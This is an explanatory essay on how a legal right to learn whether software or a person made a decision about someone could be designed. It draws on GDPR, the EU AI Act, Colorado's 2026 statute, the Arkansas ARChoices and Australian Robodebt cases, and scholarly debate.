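# The right to know whether a machine or a person made a decision: how such a right can be designed

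## What it means to know whether a machine or a person decided

The right to know whether a machine or a person made a decision entitles the person the decision concerns to learn which steps software carried out and which a human did. It applies to decisions such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job application or cutting home care. In some cases software alone determines the outcome, while in others it produces a score, ranking or recommendation that an employee sees when deciding. In the broad sense, automated decision-making covers both, since it means using software output to make, or help make, a decision about a person. The threshold is the degree of machine influence at which a decision falls under the right, and it varies by law. A person's part in a decision counts as human involvement only if it is substantial enough that the law in question does not treat the decision as automated.

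The duty to tell rests on the deployer, the business or public body that uses the software to decide, not on the developer that built it. The deployer must supply some information unprompted, in a notice given before or with the decision. It gives other information only if the affected person demands it through an access request. The most important part of the notice here is the statement of roles, which lists the steps that software carried out and the steps that a person carried out. Some deployers must also publish a register, a public list of the systems they use to make decisions.

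Under CERN's *Rights wrt automated decision-making*, a page of the physics laboratory's privacy rules, people have a right "to be told if a computer or algorithm is making decisions about you", provided the decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect. The page refers anyone who wants to find out to the privacy notice of the service concerned, so a right to be told can in practice leave people to look up the answer themselves.

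### Four rights that resemble it

People often confuse this right with the right to an explanation, which concerns reasons. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on how people challenge algorithmic decisions, describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". Those reasons would read the same if a loan officer had applied them, so she still does not know whether a person or a machine decided. Someone can also know that a machine decided without knowing why. A job candidate who learns only that an opaque system rejected them "has nothing to challenge", according to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026).

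Statutes tend to put the right to know and the right to an explanation in one article. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes, entitles people to an explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. The system's role falls under the right to know and the main elements under the right to an explanation, so a drafter who copies the article is taking on two duties and may want to word them separately. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, also separates the ability to inspect and copy the data an organisation holds about oneself from the ability to demand meaningful information about how it used them. This distinction matters for the right to know because even a complete copy of a person's file may not show whether anybody read it.

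Human review is reconsideration of a decision by a person who has the authority to change it. The right to know leaves the decision in place and entitles the affected person to learn how it was made. Colorado's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), treats the two separately. Before a deployer lets software materially influence an important decision, it must give notice that it uses such software. If an adverse decision follows (one that refuses, ends, reduces or worsens what the person sought or had), the deployer has thirty days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The person may then ask for human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". That qualifier applies only to the review, so an employer with a good commercial reason to refuse one would still have to tell the applicant what the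 software did.

An opt-out applies before the decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) distinguishes it from an appeal, which adds a further look by a human, while an opt-out provides a human from the start. *The right to human decision* adds a stronger form, which excludes machines from certain kinds of decision. The paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed some right to a human decision. It also warns that the line between a "human" and an "AI" decision is not always clear and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. The right to know faces the same problem and should therefore be defined by the steps in a decision, because a deployer that must answer either "machine" or "person" will often find that neither is accurate.

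The right to know that one is talking to a chatbot concerns the conversation, not who makes the decision. It falls under Article 50 of the AI Act, whose transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. Tech Jacks Solutions lists chatbot disclosure among those duties. A chatbot may collect an applicant's answers and pass them to a manager who decides everything, while another applicant may receive a letter signed by a manager with a result that no manager considered. From chatbot disclosure, the first applicant would learn something rather unimportant and the second would learn nothing. Colorado's legislators also separated chatting from deciding. Their definition of decision-making technology excludes tools that chat with consumers, so long as nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and a usage policy forbids that use.

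### Why the other rights depend on it

In its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the White House called notice "a prerequisite for achieving the other protections in this framework". This is clearest for the opt-out, because people can decline automation only if they know about it beforehand.

Applicants need to know how the deployer made a decision to know whether they have a right to human review, and only the deployer has that information. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision, but only when the decision rests solely on automated processing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law article from 2019, observes that these safeguards therefore cover only a very small number of automated decisions. State, Bringas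 Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, treat an explanation as a prerequisite for contesting an automated decision, since a person has to understand a result before arguing with it.

Two cases in the Blueprint suggest that people who don't know a decision was automated can still contest the outcome, but not the algorithm behind it. In one, an older client with disabilities lost Medicaid-funded care at home. The client's lawyer could not work out why, because the cut went against past practice, and learned only from a witness at a court hearing that the state had adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility. The client had contested the cut, but the lawyer could not contest the algorithm until the witness revealed it. In the other case, a child welfare agency opened a formal investigation of a parent based on an algorithmic risk assessment, without ever telling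 the parent that it was collecting data for one. The parent could protest against the investigation but had no way to say that the score was wrong.

Some protections work even when the individual does not know whether a machine or a person decided. An auditor can test a hiring system for bias without applicants knowing, and a ban on machine decisions binds the deployer whether or not the public has read it. If a law entitles people to reasons or an appeal after every refusal, they can use those rights without asking who decided. People need to know that a machine decided when a right applies only to automated decisions and they must invoke it themselves.

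Knowing whether a machine or a person made a decision is not enough to challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* argues that scholars have confused explaining a decision, which treats it as final, with being able to challenge it, which assumes that it may be wrong. A borrower who is refused a loan needs evidence as well as reasons to challenge the refusal. If she knows that software made the decision, she knows what kind of evidence to ask for.

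### From credit files to AI statutes

The U.S. Congress wrote an early form of this idea into the Fair Credit Reporting Act, part of *Public Law 91-508* (1970). Section 615 applied to anyone who denied someone credit, insurance or a job, or charged them more for credit or insurance, "either wholly or partly" because of a consumer report. They had to tell the person that the report was a reason and name the agency that supplied it. For thirty days after receiving this notice, the person could learn free of charge what was in the agency's file. The person could also dispute any item in it. The agency then had to reinvestigate, unless it had reasonable grounds to think the dispute frivolous, and delete whatever it could no longer verify. The act did not require anyone to disclose whether a person or a computer had evaluated the report.

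Three years later, an advisory committee of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) explained why such a notice was necessary. Few people sued over harmful record-keeping, and *Safeguards for Privacy*, a chapter of HEW's 1973 report, gives as one possible reason that the individual "may never discover" that a record caused the trouble. A summary of the report's principles in Creative Computing (1976) begins with the rule that no file of personal data should exist in secret.

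Europe had begun legislating at the same time. The German state of Hesse adopted the first known data-protection law in 1970, and Sweden's took effect in 1973, according to the French privacy regulator CNIL's first report, *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980). In France the push came from a 1974 scandal, when the press revealed SAFARI, a project to use the social security number as a single identifier across all public files. The resulting law, France's *Act 78-17 on Data Processing, Data Files and Individual Liberties* (1978), covered decisions as well as files. It forbade courts to base a judgment of human conduct on an automatic profile of the person, and it forbade public bodies and businesses to base one solely on such a profile. Its third section entitled everyone to know and dispute the data and the logic of automatic processing "the results of which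 are asserted against him". Because this right did not include the word "solely", it reached further than the prohibition on public bodies and businesses.

Later European law mostly kept the narrow version. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, sometimes requires organisations to disclose that they use automated decision-making and to give meaningful information about its logic. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the GDPR's provision on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, and that the earlier EU rule was a dead letter. The paper contrasts the GDPR with Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty, which entitles people to obtain, on request, the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them, whether or not the machine acted alone.

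The 2022 Blueprint, which had no legal force, returned to the broad version, saying people should know how and why a system determined an outcome even when the system "is not the sole input". Proposals from 2023 used different wording. Consumer Watchdog's *Unseen Hand* (2023) asked California's privacy agency to cover decisions based on "fully or partially automated processing", while an Australian government review, as Pasquale reports, proposed a right to information about "substantially automated decisions". These adverbs set how automated a decision must be to qualify, so each covers a different number of people.

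Statutes adopted since 2024 address the software's role directly. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and Article 86 contains the right to an explanation. The National Law Review reports that an amendment of July 2026 moved the application date for the stand-alone high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Colorado also passed an AI act in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Over half a century, what must be disclosed has shifted from the record behind a decision, to the logic of the processing, to the part that software played.

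### An invented employer with 10,000 applicants

In the Blueprint's hiring example, an applicant might not know whether a person rejected their résumé or an algorithm "moved them to the bottom of the list". Both can be true at once, as the example below shows using an invented employer and invented numbers.

An employer advertises a job that requires a professional licence and receives 10,000 applications. Software checks each one for a valid licence and rejects 2,000. A model scores the other 8,000, and the system rejects the lowest 5,000 without anyone reviewing them. Recruiters see the remaining 3,000, ranked from highest score to lowest. They invite 600 to interview and reject 2,400.

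| Step | Who or what acts | Applicants at the start | Rejected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence check | Software with a fixed rule | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Score and cutoff | Software with a model | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Reading in ranked order | Recruiters, guided by the model's ranking | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 |

The employer thus rejects 9,400 people, 7,000 of them without a person looking at their applications. If it sends them all the same two-line refusal, none of them can tell at which step they were rejected.

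Different groups of applicants may need to be told different things. The 5,000 below the cutoff look like the simplest case of a machine decision, though someone at the company chose the cutoff. The 2,000 without a licence were rejected under a rule that a clerk could have applied with the same result, unless the software misread a valid licence. It would be accurate to tell the 2,400 that a recruiter rejected them, but an applicant ranked 2,900th may have had only a few seconds of a tired recruiter's attention because of a score they never saw. The 600 whom the recruiters invited also owe their place partly to the model, but they have no rejection to contest. If the employer offers an opt-out, it needs to tell all 10,000 about the software before they apply.

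## Deciding what the right is meant to achieve

A drafter needs to settle what the right is for before deciding whom to tell, when and about what. A notice sent after a decision can help someone correct a mistake in a welfare payment, but it will usually come too late for a borrower who wants a lender with human underwriters. *Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?*, by the legal scholar Orly Lobel, lists seven reasons people give for wanting to know: dignity, control, trust, authenticity, privacy, artistic experience and ownership. Authenticity, artistic experience and ownership mostly concern images, news and art, so they give little reason to disclose whether a person or a machine refused a loan. Lobel concludes that there is no broad need to tell human from machine, and that whether people need to know depends on the goal.

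### Contesting errors

The most practical argument for the right is that people who don't know how a decision was made will look for the mistake in the wrong place. In Arkansas, the ARChoices programme pays for aides who bathe, dress and feed people at home. According to *ARChoices*, a guide for clients from Legal Aid of Arkansas, a state nurse used to visit, ask questions and set the number of hours. From 2016 the nurse still visited and asked more than 280 questions, but software sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Since the visit looked much the same, a recipient whose hours were cut could easily have believed that the nurse had cut them.

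The state's review found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. One of them was Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia, whose care fell from 46 hours a week to 35. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), the inventor of the algorithms found at trial that the state's software had wrongly put her in a less severe group. The federal judge held that the state had given inadequate notice of the change and ordered it to restore her hours until it explained the specific reasons in writing.

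The nurse could have recorded an answer wrongly, the software could have sorted the answers wrongly, or the department could have given a group too few hours. A doctor's statement might correct the nurse's answer, but not a programming fault. Recipients received a notice and an 18-page assessment report. Even so, Legal Aid of Arkansas advised clients whose notice did not explain the cut to tell the hearing officer that they did not know "what I must prove in order to keep my hours". Recipients would have learned from a statement of roles that the nurse no longer set the hours. But the statement would not have exposed the fault in Jacobs's case, which came out only when the inventor checked the result.

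Australia's Robodebt scheme made a cruder mistake. In the second half of the 2010s, the government compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported with their annual tax records. If someone did not supply payslips, software could spread the year's income evenly across the fortnights and treat the discrepancy as a debt. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, then claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports no income. Averaging gives her $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she seems to have been overpaid. Early letters did not make this method clear, and the government later conceded in court that a debt could not lawfully rest on averaging alone. Telling the woman that a computer had calculated her debt would have helped her little. She needed to know that the software had assumed steady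 earnings and that no official had checked the assumption.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside general regulation. To support such a right, a deployer needs to notify people only of adverse decisions, but the drafter has to define "adverse" carefully. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe a husband and wife who both applied for the Apple Card in 2019. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A duty to give notice only of refusals would not have covered her, because she got the card.

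### Dignity

Some supporters of the right think people are owed an account of how power was used on them, whether or not the result was wrong. Wilcox (2026), in *The Writ and the Machine*, an opinion piece by the founder of an AI company, compares this with habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to state the cause of a detention. Wilcox complains that existing transparency rules inform regulators, auditors and researchers, while the person affected is told nothing. He praises a Massachusetts bill, filed on 4 August 2026, that would entitle people to learn that a system was used and what it inferred about them. The bill calls this "a right to visibility, not a right to veto".

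Lobel points out that appeals to dignity can mean either that knowing whether a machine decided matters in itself, or that certain decisions need a human touch. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) takes the second view and argues that humans should have the final say, or at least review decisions, in areas such as credit, health care and employment. A notice that a machine made the decision does not provide that human involvement and can only tell people when to ask for it.

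In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that dignity favours human decisions at all. An official who ranks claimants in a hurry, and may take a dislike to one of them, can be more humiliating than an impersonal machine. This is a serious objection to requiring human decisions, but a weaker one to the right to know, because someone who would rather face a machine also has an interest in learning whether they did. The dignity argument for the right to know has two other weaknesses. If knowing changes nothing, it is hard to say how much expense it justifies. The argument also gives no reason to limit the right to refusals, since a successful applicant whom no person considered has as good a claim to be told as an unsuccessful one.

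### Choosing whom to deal with

People can choose between a human and a machine, or opt out, only if they are told before they apply. At that stage a deployer can only describe how its system works in general, because the reasons for an individual decision do not exist yet. Kim and Routledge equate this advance information with traditional informed consent and argue that it is not enough. Firms reuse data in ways that nobody can predict when a customer agrees, so the customer also needs an assurance that the firm will explain itself later. That explanation can help the customer seek redress or decide to leave.

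For advance notice to give people a choice, they also need an alternative. A borrower can compare lenders, but an ARChoices recipient cannot apply to another department, so notice gives her no choice unless the law lets her opt out. She might still use it to prepare. Legal Aid of Arkansas advised clients to collect recent medical records before the nurse came and to ask what scores were possible for each answer, which is sensible advice for anyone whose answers will go into a formula.

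### Public control over power handed to machines

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher is concerned with citizens as a group. An algocracy, in Danaher's sense, is a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people deal with one another and with the authorities. Such a system may still have human officials. Danaher distinguishes hiddenness (the covert collection and use of data) from opacity (people's inability to understand the basis of a decision) and considers opacity at least as serious a worry.

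Danaher's argument draws on the work of the political philosopher David Estlund. If we judge public decisions by their results, and some people are better at getting good results, we seem bound to give those people the power. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts. The better they perform, the stronger the case for deferring to them, and the fewer chances citizens have to take part in decisions or understand them. On Danaher's view, legitimacy depends on the procedure as well as the outcome, so good results cannot make up for every loss of participation. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only because of the violations of people's rights that follow from it.

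On either account, telling people that a system exists does not make it understandable. Senior staff and the head of the Arkansas division that ran ARChoices testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the department also admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had based each group's hours on. The department could have told Jacobs in a letter that software set her hours, but it could not have given her the evidence for the number.

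Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the department had hidden the algorithm from public input and oversight (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight*, 2017). In May 2018 a judge ordered the department to stop using the algorithm, finding that it had not given adequate public notice before applying it to about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). The department then issued an emergency rule with the same method. The trial court held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed, finding that the department had made the rule properly (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). A public notice requirement can thus force an agency to adopt its formula openly without improving the formula.

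Even perfect individual letters would not have given the public enough information. The department told the court it did not regularly count how many people the system had cut, and it provided no data on the size of the cuts. Public control therefore needs a register that records the systems' results as well as their names.

### Protecting the market for human work

Salomé Viljoen, a law professor writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, defends disclosure on economic grounds. The newspaper chain McClatchy introduced an AI tool that turns reporters' work into new articles, and managers wanted to publish these under human bylines, partly so that Google would rank them higher. Journalists at several of its papers responded with a byline strike. If readers cannot tell human writing from AI writing, a publisher that pays people to write gets no reward for the expense. Viljoen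 expects voluntary labels to be inadequate for the same reason, since customers will rarely catch a company that cheats. Contract law in many places already requires whichever party can easily discover a hidden defect to disclose it, and a company already knows whether it used AI.

One objection is that people who can't tell human work from a machine's should not care about the difference. Viljoen answers that commercial law does not require shoppers to justify wanting to know whether a product is American-made. Still, Viljoen treats disclosure as a stopgap and has more faith in giving workers collective rights over the data used to build their replacements.

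Viljoen writes about AI content and AI agents that pass as human, and the argument is weaker for decisions about people. A bank customer might pay extra for a human underwriter if every bank had to say whether it employed any, but a job applicant does not pay for the recruiter's time and has little influence over how the employer uses it. Bhorat (2023), in *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, describes how the South African retailer Pick n Pay tried self-service tills in 2016, faced a union boycott and soon dropped them. Cashiers and shoppers could see the tills but could not have seen a model that screened job applications, so a law meant to protect human work would have to inform staff and customers as well as applicants.

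### The case against a general right

In a later essay, *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) states that there should be no default, overarching right to know that AI produced a decision. She fears that disclosure can make people distrust a system that works better than the human alternative, a possibility that experiments have tested. She also thinks that lawmakers judge machines by their failures in absolute terms and seldom compare them with people. She proposes "automation rights" instead: a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms humans. There is a precedent in aviation, where aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

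Lobel's objection is strongest against a bare label saying that AI made the decision, which invites prejudice and conveys little else. It is weaker against a statement of what the machine and the people involved each did. Her own proposal would need such a statement, because a person entitled to a machine's decision could not otherwise discover that a clerk had overridden it. This is a reason to draft the duty neutrally, so that it covers human steps as well as automated ones.

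Huq argues against a right to a human decision, considering only decisions by the state. Where a person or a machine could do the same task, Huq says, the machine will often make fewer errors, and a human reviewer may undo its correct results along with its mistakes. Huq's example is the United States federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. Huq acknowledges that machine errors can harm people. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost housing assistance because of a faulty automated background check until one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq would rather improve the machine than guarantee everyone a human decision, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Huq would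 not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgment or for which nothing measurable can be predicted.

Most of this does not weaken the case for a right merely to know. A notice does not replace the machine's decision, so it introduces no human error unless it leads to a review. People would also need notice to use the proposed right to a well-calibrated machine, if they had to invoke it themselves. Huq's doubts about individual rights as a remedy for unequal power are harder to answer. People acting separately are poorly placed to challenge a state or a large company, which is another reason not to rely on individual notices for public control.

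Other scholars draw different lessons from the same criticism. Cary Coglianese, in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review), sides with Huq and expects that people may one day demand machine decisions. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that this right has failed, on dignity as well as accuracy, but wants new ways for people to shape and contest automated decisions. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, dispute the premise that flaws in human judgment make machines an improvement. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. If they are right, people who know whether a human or a machine decided their case also know something about the kind of judgment they received, even when a machine would have been more accurate.

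### What people say they want

Opinion polls are less useful for deciding what the right should achieve than their headlines suggest. Lobel writes that most Americans want to know when they are interacting with AI, citing a 2023 Pew Research Center summary. But interacting with AI can mean chatting with a bot, which is different from losing a job because of an automated score. Viljoen cites a more recent Pew poll in which Americans broadly accepted some AI in weather modelling and fraud detection but opposed it for advice on faith or relationships. In another poll Viljoen cites, 66% of people had never knowingly listened to AI-generated music, but listeners often can't tell, so some of them may have heard it without knowing.

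The polls, as reported in these sources, do not measure how many people want to be told who decided their loan, job or benefits. A better question would name the decision and include a drawback, for instance whether applicants want to be told that software rejected them before anyone read their form, even if the answer takes longer to arrive. Popular demand matters most to the arguments from choice and from the market, because they rest on what people prefer, but Jacobs would have needed to correct a mistake just as much if nobody else had wanted a notice.

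### What each purpose requires

If the right is meant to help people contest decisions, the invented employer would have to notify the 9,400 rejected applicants. If it is meant to give applicants a choice, all 10,000 would need notice in advance. If it is meant to give the public control, there would have to be a register entry that even someone who never applied can read. A drafter who can secure only one of these should probably start with contestation, because it addresses the harm with the clearest evidence and imposes the narrowest duty.

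| Purpose | Scope | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting errors | Adverse decisions, including worse terms | With the decision | Statement of roles, the data and assumptions used, and how to object |
| Dignity | All significant decisions, favourable or not | With the decision at the latest | Whether a person considered the case, in plain language |
| Choosing whom to deal with | Decisions for which the person has an alternative or an opt-out | Before the person applies | The software's general role and the available alternatives |
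| Public control | Every system used for significant decisions | Before use, with regular updates | Register entry giving the system's purpose, method, responsible official and results |
| Protecting the market for human work | Services that compete for customers, and workplaces that automate | Before purchase or introduction | Which work people do and which work software does, in a form that allows comparison |

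## Choosing the kind of law that carries the right

A legislature can use a privacy act, a consumer code or the rules of administrative procedure to require organisations to disclose what software did and what a person did in making a decision. The choice determines who can invoke the right, which organisations must comply and which authority hears complaints. Under the French or Finnish rules for public bodies, for example, the invented employer would not have to disclose this to its 9,400 rejected applicants, because it is a private company.

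| Form | Who holds the right | Against whom | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The individual whose personal data the deployer uses | Businesses and usually public bodies | Use of personal data in an automated decision | Decisions about companies, places or groups that use no personal data |
| Consumer protection | Consumers, sometimes defined to include job applicants | Businesses, and public bodies if the statute names them | A decision in a listed field, such as lending or housing | Fields outside the list |
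| Duty of public bodies to state how they decided | Anyone who receives an official decision, often including companies | Public bodies | The decision itself | Private lenders, employers and insurers |
| Freedom of information | Anyone | Public bodies | A request for a record that exists | Private deployers, and whatever nobody wrote down |
| Employment | Workers, applicants or their representatives | Employers and work platforms | Use of a system to hire or manage people | Customers, benefit claimants and, where only a works council holds the right, most applicants |
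| Human or constitutional right | Everyone | Mainly the state | Interference with a protected right | Most private decisions, unless a statute or court extends the right to them |

Many existing laws combine these forms.

| Law | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | Disclose solely automated decisions with serious effects, both when collecting data and on request | Applies since May 2018 |
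| EU: proposal to amend GDPR Article 22 | Would change when such decisions are lawful | Pending |
| EU: AI Act, Article 26(11) | Tell people that a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 50 | Disclose chatbots and some synthetic content | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role on request | Applies since 2 August 2026, though arguably without effect until December 2027 |
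| EU: Platform Work Directive | Tell platform workers and their representatives about automated systems | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Give notice of the software, then describe its role after an adverse decision | Signed 14 May 2026; duties start 1 January 2027 |
| California: privacy regulations | Give notice before using software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | In force since 1 January 2026; existing users have until 1 January 2027 |
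| Illinois: Human Rights Act amendment | Tell employees about AI used in hiring, promotion and dismissal | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Australia: Privacy Principle 1.7 | Describe automated decisions in the privacy policy | Takes effect 10 December 2026 |
| France: code on relations between the public and the administration | State in the decision that an algorithm contributed to it | In force since 2017 |
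| Finland: Administrative Procedure Act, chapter 8b | State in the decision that software made it | In force since 1 May 2023 |
| Spain: Workers' Statute, Article 64 | Tell works councils how algorithms affect working conditions and jobs | In force since 2021 |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Inform people about significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement | These provisions in force since February 2026 |
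| Quebec: Law 25 | Disclose an exclusively automated decision no later than the decision itself | These provisions in force since September 2023 |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | Explain fully automated decisions on request and publish the criteria for them | In force since March 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Tell users in advance about high-impact AI | In force since January 2026 |
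| Council of Europe: Framework Convention on AI | Give affected people enough information to contest decisions | Open for signature since September 2024; binds only states that ratify it, after at least five ratifications |

### Data protection

Data protection law is the usual choice, and it is convenient because most countries already have a regulator and a procedure for access requests. The duties that legislators have added vary widely. Quebec requires a notice to the individual, while Australia requires only that the organisation's privacy policy, which most applicants will never open, describe the kinds of decisions its programs make.

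The main gap in data-protection law concerns decisions that use no personal data. If a transport authority uses a model to choose which bus routes to cut, working only from passenger totals, it owes no data-protection notice to a nurse who loses her night bus. The GDPR doesn't protect companies either, so a small firm refused a loan will usually have no claim in its own name. The gap is smaller for decisions about individuals. A lender may set its prices by postcode, but it still processes an applicant's data when it attaches a price to her name. Data protection therefore suits a right meant to help individuals contest errors much better than one meant to give the public control.

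Putting the right in a general privacy statute also exposes it to every later reform of that statute. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions with serious effects unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new version was no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions. The governments' first draft appeared to drop that change, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

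An April 2026 compromise keeps the prohibition but loosens the contract exception, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A bank could treat an automated decision as necessary for a loan contract even if an employee could have made it. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, talks can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

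The dispute affects the right to know indirectly. Articles 13 to 15 take their definition of an automated decision from Article 22, so a looser contract exception would permit more decisions that deployers must disclose. People would keep the right to be told about these decisions but lose some protection against them. The April compromise also mentions a clarification of when a deployer may treat an access request as excessive because the person making it has an abusive intention. A drafter should watch that clause closely, because an employer may consider a rejected applicant's request abusive if the applicant is gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

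### Consumer protection

Colorado placed its law under consumer protection, although the law's "consumers" include people seeking jobs, school places and public benefits. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). On that view, a deployer that conceals the software's role misleads the other party, which is close to Viljoen's comparison with hidden defects.

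This form doesn't automatically close the gap in data-protection law. Colorado defines the technology as one that "processes personal data", so a legislature that copies the definition also copies the old limit. Deleting those words would extend the duty to a decision about a person based entirely on, say, neighbourhood statistics, and nobody would need to argue over whether the statistics became personal data when they were used.

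Colorado leaves enforcement to the attorney general and creates no new right for individuals to sue. An applicant who suspects that software was used without disclosure must therefore persuade the attorney general to act. She can still ask the deployer for her personal data and have factual errors in it corrected.

California's rules combine the two forms. They are regulations under a privacy statute, but the statute calls the people it protects "consumers," a term that includes employees and job applicants as well as customers. The statute applies only to for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds, so it does not cover a state benefits office.

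### Product regulation and the AI Act's dates

The AI Act fits none of the six forms well. It is largely product regulation, and its duties depend on the kind of system, whether or not the system uses personal data. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 26(11) requires deployers of systems for these uses to tell people that they are subject to the system, even if it only assists a human. Article 26(7) also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

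The EU has postponed both duties. The European Parliament gave final approval in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Yet an employer does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant that software scored her. The duty to inform was delayed along with much harder engineering duties because it was in the same chapter.

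Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended commencement article, which sets no separate date for Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. A deployer can argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. A rejected borrower can answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 by name. Both readings are plausible. A drafter can avoid the problem by having the right take effect on the same date as the definitions it relies on.

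### Duties of public bodies to state how they decided

Public bodies in many countries already have to give reasons for their decisions, and some legislatures have added a duty to mention any software used. This kind of law doesn't depend on personal data, and it puts the information in a letter the person is already going to read.

In France, an authority that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must state this explicitly in the decision. The recipient can then ask for the rules behind the processing and the main features of how the authority applied them. Like the 1978 French right to know the logic of processing, this duty extends beyond solely automated decisions. An official who grants a housing application after reading a computed score must still mention the algorithm in the letter.

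Finland regulates fewer decisions but attaches more conditions to them. In 2019 the Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the tax administration for automating tax decisions without a proper legal basis or a clear answer to which official was responsible. Parliament responded with general rules for the whole administration, which have applied since May 2023. They allow an authority to issue a decision that no official has checked and approved, on these conditions:

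- The case contains nothing that calls for individual judgment, or an official has already assessed the parts that do.
- The software follows processing rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the applicable law. This rules out a model that works out its own criteria from past cases.
- An individual can ask the authority to reconsider free of charge, and a person must handle that request. The authority need not offer this if it granted everything the applicant asked for and the decision affects nobody else.
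- The authority has documented and tested the process, assigned responsibility for it and adopted a formal decision to put it into use.
- The decision sent to the person says that it was automated.

Arkansas's care programme might well have met the first two of these conditions, because a nurse assessed each recipient and software then applied a formula written by people. Under these rules, Ethel Jacobs's family would have learned from the letter that software had set her hours, and could have asked an official to reconsider them without going to court. But the Finnish duty to disclose applies only when no official approves the outcome. If a clerk had formally signed off the computed hours, the French rule would still have required the authority to mention the software, but the Finnish rules would not.

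For public bodies, combining the French trigger with the Finnish safeguards would make a stronger model than either country's law, though neither law helps people refused by a private bank.

### Freedom of information

A freedom-of-information law lets anyone request records, including journalists and researchers whom the decision does not affect, which makes it useful for public oversight. It does little for a person with an appeal deadline, who has to suspect that a system exists before asking for documents about it. It also covers only records that exist, so no request could have produced the data that the Arkansas department had lost.

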